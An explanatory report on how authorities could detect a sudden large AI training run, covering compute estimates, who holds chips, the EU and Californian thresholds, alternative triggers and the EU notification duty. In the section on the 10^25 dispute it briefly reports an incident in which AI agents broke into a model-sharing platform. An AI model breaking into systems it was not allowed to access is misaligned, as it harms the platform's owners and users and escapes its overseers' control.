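# Detecting a sudden large AI training run: compute thresholds, reporting duties and cloud customer checks

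## Training runs, computing capacity and who holds it

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The developer then passes batches of data through the network, using thousands of specialised chips at once, and adjusts the parameters after each batch so that the output gradually improves. Training a large model usually takes weeks or months.

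Governments are interested in these runs because the amount of computation is one of the few things about a model that anyone can estimate before it exists. Several laws therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a developer has duties to an authority. Outsiders can also see much of the chip buying and construction that a growing AI company does. But some companies and states already have the chips to begin a very large run within days, and outsiders may well not hear of it in time.

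Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a test, and the training software strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. The model has to produce its attempts before the software can score them, so much of this second stage consists of running the model.

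Running a model is called inference. It happens when a customer asks a chatbot a question and when the developer's own staff use an unreleased model (internal use). Training and inference need broadly the same chips, so a developer with a fixed number of them has to divide them between serving users and training new models. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI hardware, puts OpenAI's split in 2025 at roughly half for inference and half for research and development. In 2024, the year for which the institute has worked out a further breakdown, most of the research and development share went to experiments rather than final training runs.

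### Measuring a run

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures the size of a run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or cluster. The two differ as distance differs from speed. Confusing them causes a lot of trouble, because a law may set its limit in FLOP while nearly all public data on chips are in FLOP/s.

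There are two standard ways to estimate the size of a run. The first works from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, or four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count. The formula suits pretraining but fits reinforcement learning badly, because the model also uses operations to generate its attempts.

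The second estimate works from the hardware and covers both stages:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is always well below one, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips, and some of them fail. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). With the more precise 16-bit numbers, its peak is about half that, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. So 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second. Over 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), that comes to about 10^25 FLOP.

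Together, the two formulas give a run's duration. The model in the first example would keep those 10,000 chips busy for 1.5 million seconds, about 17 days. With 100,000 chips, the same amount of computation would take less than two days if utilisation held steady, though it would probably fall slightly at that scale. A large fleet that is idle or could be diverted is therefore worrying, because a big enough one can pass the thresholds in current law, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, within hours or days.

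Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about eighty times the worked example. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

### Who holds the chips

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's own seventh-generation AI chips, called TPUs, count as 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the measure as an imperfect proxy that rests on specifications on paper, and most of the sales estimates behind it have error ranges spanning a factor of about two.

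Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because installation takes time, only about 16 million were running if the delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

These figures are a year old. According to a November 2026 finding on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 20 million would grow to about 50 million by the end of 2026. This extrapolation is cautious compared with the tripling in 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount added each quarter is itself growing about 2.5-fold a year.

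The best figures on who uses computing capacity, as distinct from who owns it, cover five American developers at the end of 2025. They come from the September 2026 explorer and replace rougher guesses that the institute published in May.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 (median) | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
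| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly its parent company's, some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

The median estimates for the five best-equipped laboratories add up to about 6.1 million chips. That is 38% of the chips in operation if installation takes three months, and about half if it takes six. In both cases, roughly half or more of the world's AI compute was outside these laboratories.

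The laboratories' share is probably rising. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You finds that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year and that Anthropic's reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The May analysis expected both companies' computing power to roughly quadruple during 2026, which would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

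Much of the remaining computing capacity ranks advertisements and posts, because Meta's and Google's recommender systems are now large AI models. Smaller developers use some of it for their own language models. Other chips run openly downloadable models, generate images and video, or support work in biology and robotics. Nobody has published a full breakdown of how this capacity is used.

Ownership of computing capacity is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents. According to a longform.social article that relays Epoch AI's estimates, Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle a little over 1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the capacity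 they use. When a developer rents a cluster, the company that owns it might notice a large training run, but no second company is involved when Google or Meta trains a model on its own chips.

The remaining 29%, close to 6 million H100-equivalents, belongs to smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms and a large group that Epoch AI cannot break down. Any of these owners may be a compute holder, meaning a company or state that owns or rents enough chips to start a large run. To carry out the run, a holder also needs people who can train a large model and a fast network between the chips, which clusters built for inference may lack.

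Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese holdings are the least certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates for Chinese companies, and there may be many of them. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electrical power. All of OpenAI's chips together drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the smuggled chips are roughly similar to OpenAI's, they amount to a million H100-equivalents or more, about as many as Anthropic was using at that time.

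### A sudden run

A sudden run is a large training run that a compute holder starts by redirecting chips it has already installed, with no new construction. A rival's unexpected release or a government order might prompt one.

Ordinary growth in computing capacity is slow and hard to hide. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), reporting on Epoch AI's data, gives construction times from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the largest sites. During that time, the owner applies for permits and buys enough chips to show up in the seller's accounts. Epoch AI finds new sites through company announcements, news reports, social media posts and satellite images. An observer can use this evidence to estimate how much computing power a site has or soon will have, but not to determine what the chips are computing. For example, the largest known site, SpaceXAI's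 Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents by the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That figure would be the same whether the chips were answering customers or training a new model.

Computing capacity can change hands without new construction. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A deal of that size between two companies becomes news, but a company can shift capacity between its own teams without a contract.

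OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how much computing capacity a developer could redirect. If research and development still took half of the company's capacity at the end of 2025, as it had over the year, it was using about 870,000 H100-equivalents, most of them probably for experiments. OpenAI could have moved these to a single training run without customers noticing.

Going further means taking chips from inference. Sevilla argues in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for inference appears to be growing much faster than supply, so every chip withdrawn costs revenue and makes the service slower or scarcer. Users would notice, but they would have trouble identifying the cause, because a surge of new customers has the same effect. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and a developer may have no power to turn those machines over to research.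 They make up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total in the table.

The premise that a switch takes days is an engineering judgement, and nobody seems to have published a measurement. It is most plausible for chips that already run experiments in one large training cluster, and much less plausible for chips scattered over many inference sites.

A sudden run has five stages at which someone might notice it. The first is planning, when managers decide on the run and engineers prepare the data and test the software on a small scale. The evidence at this stage is documents and what employees know. Even an insider may see nothing unusual, since a leading laboratory is nearly always preparing its next model. In the second stage, the laboratory reassigns chips to the run. Experiments stop, inference may shrink, and a cloud provider may see a customer's pattern of use change. This stage can last only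 hours or days.

The second formula gives the length of the run itself. During the run, the developer knows exactly how much compute it has used, but an outsider would need access to the machines or to records of their activity to know anything comparable. The end of this stage is also not sharply defined, because developers save working copies of a model during training, and a late copy may already be nearly as capable as the finished one.

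Internal use can begin as soon as training ends, on the same chips. The developer may use the model for its own research, or a state may use it for hacking, for months without telling anyone. Public release comes last, if at all, and is the only stage that outsiders are certain to notice. By then the model has been in use for some time.

The important measure is therefore the warning time, which runs from when an authority first learns of a run to when the trained model can be used. In the 17-day example, an authority that learned of the run on the third day would have two weeks' warning, while one that learned of it from the product announcement would have none. Even two weeks may pass quickly, since officials must first confirm the report, establish that they have the power to intervene, and decide what to do. The question is whether any of the means now in place would alert them early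 enough.

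## Compute thresholds and how quickly a large fleet passes them

Most reporting duties for large training runs begin at a compute threshold. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. How much warning these thresholds can provide depends first on how long a fleet takes to reach them.

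At 10^15 FLOP/s per H100-equivalent and 40% utilisation, as in the earlier example, a fleet of 100,000 performs 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second. It reaches 10^25 FLOP in 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days. The Californian threshold is ten times higher, so reaching it takes about 29 days.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Operations per second at 40% utilisation | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
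|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 × 10^18 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 4 × 10^19 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 4 × 10^20 | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

Fleets as large as the one in the bottom row exist. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each used more than a million H100-equivalents, though these were spread over many sites and tasks. Supply has since grown. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

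The seven-hour estimate in the bottom row is too optimistic, mainly because of the network between the chips. During pretraining, all the chips work on one batch of data and exchange their corrections to the parameters before starting the next. If the earlier model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens uses batches of 60 million tokens, the run has about 167,000 steps. On 10,000 chips, each step lasts nine seconds, which leaves ample time for the exchange. On a million chips, each step would have to last 0.09 seconds, and the chips would spend much of that time waiting for one another. The developer can use larger batches and so fewer steps, but beyond a certain size, a larger batch improves the model little more per step than a smaller one.

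Breakdowns add to the delay. If a chip failed on average once in five years (an illustrative figure), a run on 10,000 chips would have a failure about every four hours, and a run on a million would have one every two or three minutes. The million chips may also be spread across several buildings with slower links between them. If all this cut utilisation to 10%, the largest fleet would need 28 hours to pass 10^25 FLOP and 12 days to pass 10^26.

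Other factors can help a fleet pass a threshold sooner. Training with 8-bit numbers doubles the peak speed, and a threshold that counts operations doesn't adjust for the lower precision. Reinforcement learning also depends less on the network, because chips at different sites can generate attempts at tasks independently. The bottom row may be off by a factor of four, but a fleet of that size would still pass either threshold in under two weeks.

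### Why legislators chose compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. They recommend a compute threshold only as a first filter. A model above the threshold should come to a regulator's attention, and the precautions it needs should then depend on closer examination, such as tests of what the model can do.

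The main argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can easily calculate training compute before the run begins, from the planned size of the model and its training data. A regulator would ideally act on how dangerous a model is, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Compute also predicts capability reasonably well. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used in pretraining and how accurately the model predicts text, and models that predict text better tend to perform better on other tasks.

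Heim and Koessler add some practical advantages. A cloud provider can check how much compute a customer has used without learning the details of the model. The number is hard to cheat on, since using less compute generally produces a weaker model. And because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small developers the burden. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, that some small models may be dangerous, and that better algorithms will reduce the compute needed for a given capability, though they expected this reduction to be gradual.

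For a sudden run, the main advantage of a compute threshold is that the developer can know in advance how much compute the run will use. But an authority learns that a run has crossed the threshold only if the developer reports it or someone else has access to the records.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, thinks the thresholds are badly designed. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she points out that European and American rule-makers did not justify choosing 10^25 and 10^26, respectively, over other numbers. No model in public use exceeded 10^26 at the time, so the American threshold was based on a prediction about future models. Hooker doubts that anyone can make such predictions reliably, because researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

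Hooker's main evidence is a series of small models that beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, the number of large models that scored below the best small one grew steadily over two years. Hooker credits better training methods and better data, from which developers had removed duplicates and poor text. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, and that computation does not count as training.

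The leaderboard comparison is weaker than it looks because it sorts models by parameters, while the thresholds are set in operations. A small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large model trained on little. But Hooker's point about data and methods does not depend on the leaderboard. Nor does the objection that the rules leave loopholes in what counts as a training operation, which developers who want to stay below the threshold have a motive to find.

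Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically each year to a percentile of the models released, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. Heim and Koessler answer that Hooker's essay raises relevant difficulties but neglects what thresholds are for. If crossing the threshold only obliges a company to talk to a regulator, missing a dangerous model below it is a much more serious failure than requiring some paperwork for a harmless model above it. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many of the most capable models fall below the threshold, and in 2024 there was little evidence about that.

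### How many models will cross

A threshold can also fail as a filter if too many models exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 165 publicly released models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% range 103 to 306), and 81 will exceed 10^26 FLOP (45 to 148). When the paper was written, in April 2025, the counts were about 30 and 2.

They start from the total supply of compute and divide it up. They assume that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a detailed projection (3.4-fold) and the observed growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023 (6.3-fold), with the projection given three times the weight. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The largest run of each year receives between 5% and 50% of that training compute.

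The rest of the method concerns how developers spread compute over models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, developers together spent about eight to thirteen times as much compute on models of a given size as on models a tenth that size. In 2023, 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Kumar and Manning assume that this pattern continues. Their simulation fills each size band with randomly drawn models until it has used up the compute for that band, then counts the models above the threshold.

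The forecast has weaknesses that its authors mostly acknowledge. It draws on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which omits many obscure ones, so the true number above 10^25 could be higher. The weighting of the two growth rates is subjective. More important for a sudden run, the forecast counts only released models, so it would miss a model that a company trains for internal use. A separate projection by Epoch AI leads to a similar conclusion about policy, that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

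Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. In their median forecast, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would suit a regulator with a small staff. But if one company suddenly carried out a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and release most of that company's competitors from their duties, just when officials would most want to know whether those competitors were trying to catch up.

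### Frontier models below the line

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The 2024 debate had lacked this evidence. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by the company that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the models needed. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement, adds that some of the models were well below that level.

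Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from prices and chip specifications, suggests in the same LessWrong discussion that they used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0. Newer training methods may since have made compute about three times as effective, in which case 10^26 would now be enough to train an equally good model, and the run would take 29 days on 100,000 chips instead of 87.

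These are one commentator's guesses, and the disclosure had just led Nesov to halve an earlier estimate for another group of Claude models. Even a careful outsider can be wrong by a factor of two or more about a model that millions of people use. The counts by Kumar and Manning rest on such public estimates. If outsiders have also overestimated other companies' models, fewer models are above the thresholds than the databases suggest, and more of the capable ones are below.

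One cause of the gap is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Estimates of its speed differ widely. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses an older estimate that efficiency doubles every 16 months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, a developer could reach it with 10^25 in about four and a half years at the older rate, or about 15 months at the newer one.

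Legislators can hardly keep up with the faster rate of sixfold a year. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature annually on whether to change the definition of a frontier model, with the first recommendation due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. At that rate, the threshold would lose most of its original meaning between recommendations. Heim and Koessler's expectation of gradual change now looks doubtful.

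Compute still matters as algorithms improve. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. To that extent, a developer with few chips cannot catch up simply by copying the leaders' methods. McCandlish likewise calls compute an important basis for AI research. The Anthropic figures show that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is too high to catch every frontier model, but they do not rule out a workable threshold.

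Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between compute and capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern with smaller differences, scoring 130, 133 and 140 after nearly identical pretraining results. The comparisons are rough because Anthropic tested the models under different conditions.

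California's law counts this later training. Its 10^26 threshold covers the original run and any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Heim and Koessler had advised against counting later training. In 2024 it usually took about 1% of the compute of pretraining, and the highest share they knew of, excluding one small robotics model, was about 14%. Yet it could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in pretraining compute would.

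Those numbers suggest that a sudden run would be hard to notice. A developer with a pretrained model of 10^26 FLOP could make it much stronger by adding another 14% on 100,000 chips in four days. Developers now invest far more in reinforcement learning than they did in 2024, so the added run would probably be longer, but no public figures show by how much. Because the model would have reached the threshold before the new training started, the authority would not learn of that training from a one-time notification.

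Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, creates another gap in compute thresholds. A developer has a strong model write answers and explanations, then trains a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model may gain much of the strong model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Nesov suspects that one of the 2026 Claude models was partly trained this way on outputs from the larger Mythos. Whether the compute used to generate the strong model's outputs counts towards the smaller model's total depends on the statute. The preamble of the European law includes the generation of synthetic training data.

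If a single company trains both models, the larger one still crosses the threshold, so the filter catches the company once. No compute threshold could reveal a company that instead gathers the outputs of a competitor's model through an ordinary customer account, because it never carries out a large run.

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic treated 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's law, but since June 2026 it has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers, IT之家 reports. McCandlish argues that a threshold of 10^26 alone would miss capable models. One example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. McCandlish says the threshold kept this incident outside the rules. State officials did say that the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s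 first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). But a duty to report an incident can also depend on the harm done, so this case is weaker evidence against 10^26 than the Claude figures are.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has twice criticized the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In October 2026 Sacks wrote that a safety bill drafted by Anthropic and circulating in Congress would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to companies truly at the frontier. On 30 November Sacks added that the costs would be harder for small firms to bear than for large laboratories, which would favor established companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed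 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) gives the technical basis for the objection, which is that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

Anthropic's disclosure came four days later and weakens that comparison. If some frontier Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, they exceeded a 10^25 threshold by less than a factor of ten. McCandlish also said the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and so has more models between the two thresholds. This counters the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden others, but it wouldn't reduce the burden on a start-up that had to comply.

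Sacks has a point that compute thresholds will affect more companies over time. By the table's arithmetic, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour, it costs around $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can raise, and the price will fall. The forecast by Kumar and Manning implies that lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would roughly double the number of released models above it by 2028, to 165 worldwide. Those models would still involve far fewer companies than most of Silicon Valley. The number would come closer to Sacks's description only if the duties extended to every firm that adapts a large model for its own product.

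A second condition, based on company size, can protect start-ups. California reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic's recommendation also concerns large developers. Much of the dispute is then about drafting, because a tight definition of "large" would meet most of the objection about start-ups. However, a definition based on revenue could miss some very large fleets, such as those owned by a government laboratory or by a new company with rich backers and no sales.

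Lowering the threshold would also add less warning time for larger fleets. The run would reach the threshold 260 days sooner on 10,000 chips, 26 days sooner on 100,000 chips and 2.6 days sooner on a million. The lower threshold would bring many more models under supervision, which may be reason enough to adopt it, but it offers little extra time for the largest fleets unless the developer has to report before training starts.

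### Triggers that respond to change

A fixed threshold shows whether a run exceeds a set amount of compute, but not by how much. Once a developer has passed 10^26 FLOP, its next model is above the threshold whether it uses twice as much compute or fifty times as much. Most of the companies best able to carry out a sudden large run have already crossed the threshold. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using perhaps 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and development. A single run using all of them at 40% utilisation would have matched the compute of the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4, in 17 days. If a regulator had already listed OpenAI as a developer of frontier models, that run would not have counted as a new crossing.

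An authority could instead watch for other events, each of which requires different data and becomes visible at a different time.

| Trigger | Data the authority would need | When the figure first changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | Installed computing speed, in FLOP/s | When the owner installs the chips |
| Share of a fleet reassigned | A log of the jobs on each chip | When the developer reassigns the chips |
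| Pretraining loss | Results on a fixed set of unseen text | During pretraining |
| Measured capability | Scores on a range of tests | Late in training or afterwards |

Reporting based on cluster size has a precedent in the American executive order of 2023, since rescinded, which required owners to report computing clusters above a certain speed as well as models above a certain amount of training compute. Heim and Koessler observe that a cluster rule applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, whatever they do with it. It would therefore give an authority a list of compute holders, including those with no product or revenue, long before any of them started a run. But the reports would not reveal when a sudden run begins, because redirecting a fleet's chips does not change how many there are.

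The share of a fleet reassigned is the closest measure of a sudden large training run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used and the type of work, and publish the totals. They designed the scheme to check whether companies were slowing their research as promised. In one of their examples, research on new capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and serving customers accounts for 51%. The same database could also be used to flag a sharp rise in the research share. Anthropic has already published some figures on how it allocates compute.

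Broad categories would miss the simplest kind of sudden run, though. If a developer stops its experiments and gives their chips to one large training job, the share of compute classed as research stays the same. Detecting the run would require a finer figure, such as the share of the fleet used by the largest single job. That figure would have to be daily, because a three-day run would barely change an annual average.

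Accuracy is also a problem. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak against a company that wants to deceive, and estimate that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all chips, the error for a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 would be about 105,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in four weeks. The method could show that a company had not moved most of its chips, but it could not rule out a single run just above the Californian threshold.

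Pretraining loss is the average error a model makes when it predicts text it has not seen, so it measures the model rather than the machines that trained it. A lower loss means a better model. Researchers often express loss as perplexity, which is the same information on another scale. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in November 2026 and proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on this measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who considers it much better than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

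Pretraining loss can show when progress speeds up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's models since 2022. On a logarithmic scale, perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. No compute threshold would have shown this. But the bend dates from February, and the public did not learn of it until November. It also takes several models to establish a slope, and OpenAI's series contains only 13 in about four years. One sudden run would add a single point, and officials might disagree for some time about whether it reflected a real change in the trend.

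Loss has further faults when it is used as a rule that companies have a reason to evade. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, so o3's large advance over GPT-4o would not have shown up in it. A limit on loss might even push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Pachocki concedes that results are hard to compare between companies because they use different test texts. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a developer could cheat, for instance by training an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would appear weak because it would predict ordinary text badly. They still consider limits on loss useful as one component among others.

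Measured capability avoids these difficulties, since it does not matter how the developer achieved the result. The obstacle used to be that each test covers a narrow range of difficulty, and models soon reach full marks. Ho and colleagues get round it by placing models and tests on one scale. In their formula, a model's score on a test depends on the difference between the model's capability C and the test's difficulty D:

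score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability on that test. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. The formula was fitted to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and a sudden rise above that rate would stand out.

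It would stand out late, however. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which relies on a scale of this kind, finds that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reinforcement learning. The finding uses data up to at least November 2025, a year and a half after the change. A single strong model would be easier to spot than a change of trend, but someone has to test it first. Outsiders can normally test only the models a company has released, so only the developer has scores for a model in internal use.

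Anthropic proposes combining measures of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work on new models AI does itself. Radar Digital reports that the plan includes independent evaluators with access to the laboratories' internal processes. These evaluators could see a reassignment of chips or a jump in test scores within days if they watched continuously and could tell an authority without waiting for the company's consent. Outsiders without that access depend on what the developer must legally report and how soon.

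## The European Union's notification rule

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers to report the largest general-purpose models to the authorities, in some cases before training begins. General-purpose models are those that can perform a wide range of tasks. The requirement has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces it through its AI Office.

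Article 51 classifies the most powerful general-purpose models as having systemic risk, which subjects them to stricter rules. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is presumed if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

A large run with a narrow purpose can fall outside the rule. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only forecasts the weather normally does not qualify, even if its training exceeds that threshold. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers.

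### When the notice is due

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the developer to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks start when the model passes the threshold or when the developer learns that it will, whichever comes first.

The second of these starting points can come before training begins because, according to Recital 112 in the Act's explanatory preamble, a large run takes considerable planning and the developer allocates computing capacity in advance. Under the guidelines, the developer should estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer should notify the Commission within the two-week period. If it does not, the developer should keep track of the compute used and expected, and notify the Commission if the total passes the threshold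 or is going to.

The rule gives more warning of runs that a laboratory has prepared for months than of sudden ones. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents takes about 14.5 days at 40% utilisation. If the developer estimates the run's compute a month before the start and takes the full two weeks to notify the Commission, the notice arrives about a month before the run ends. If the developer makes the estimate the day before the start, the notice can arrive on the thirteenth day of training, with a day and a half left.

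A larger fleet can complete the whole run within the notice period. In two weeks, a million H100-equivalents perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 10% utilisation and 4.8 × 10^26 at 40%. The higher figure is about the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known run. The requirement to notify "without delay" should prevent a developer from withholding a finished estimate for 13 days, but the guidelines do not specify how much sooner the notice should come.

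### What the developer must tell the Commission

The duty falls on the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is located. An American laboratory that sells access to its model in the EU is a provider and must appoint a representative there before the model goes on sale. If a consortium commissions the model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider.

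The notice can be short. Under the guidelines, it should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the developer estimated it, including any approximations. The guidelines do not list the start date, the expected end date or the location of the chips. A developer who estimates compute from the hardware has to work out the number of chips and the length of the run, so a full description of the method might reveal both. A developer who estimates it from the size of the model and its data could submit a notice that gives the Commission no indication of when the model will be ready.

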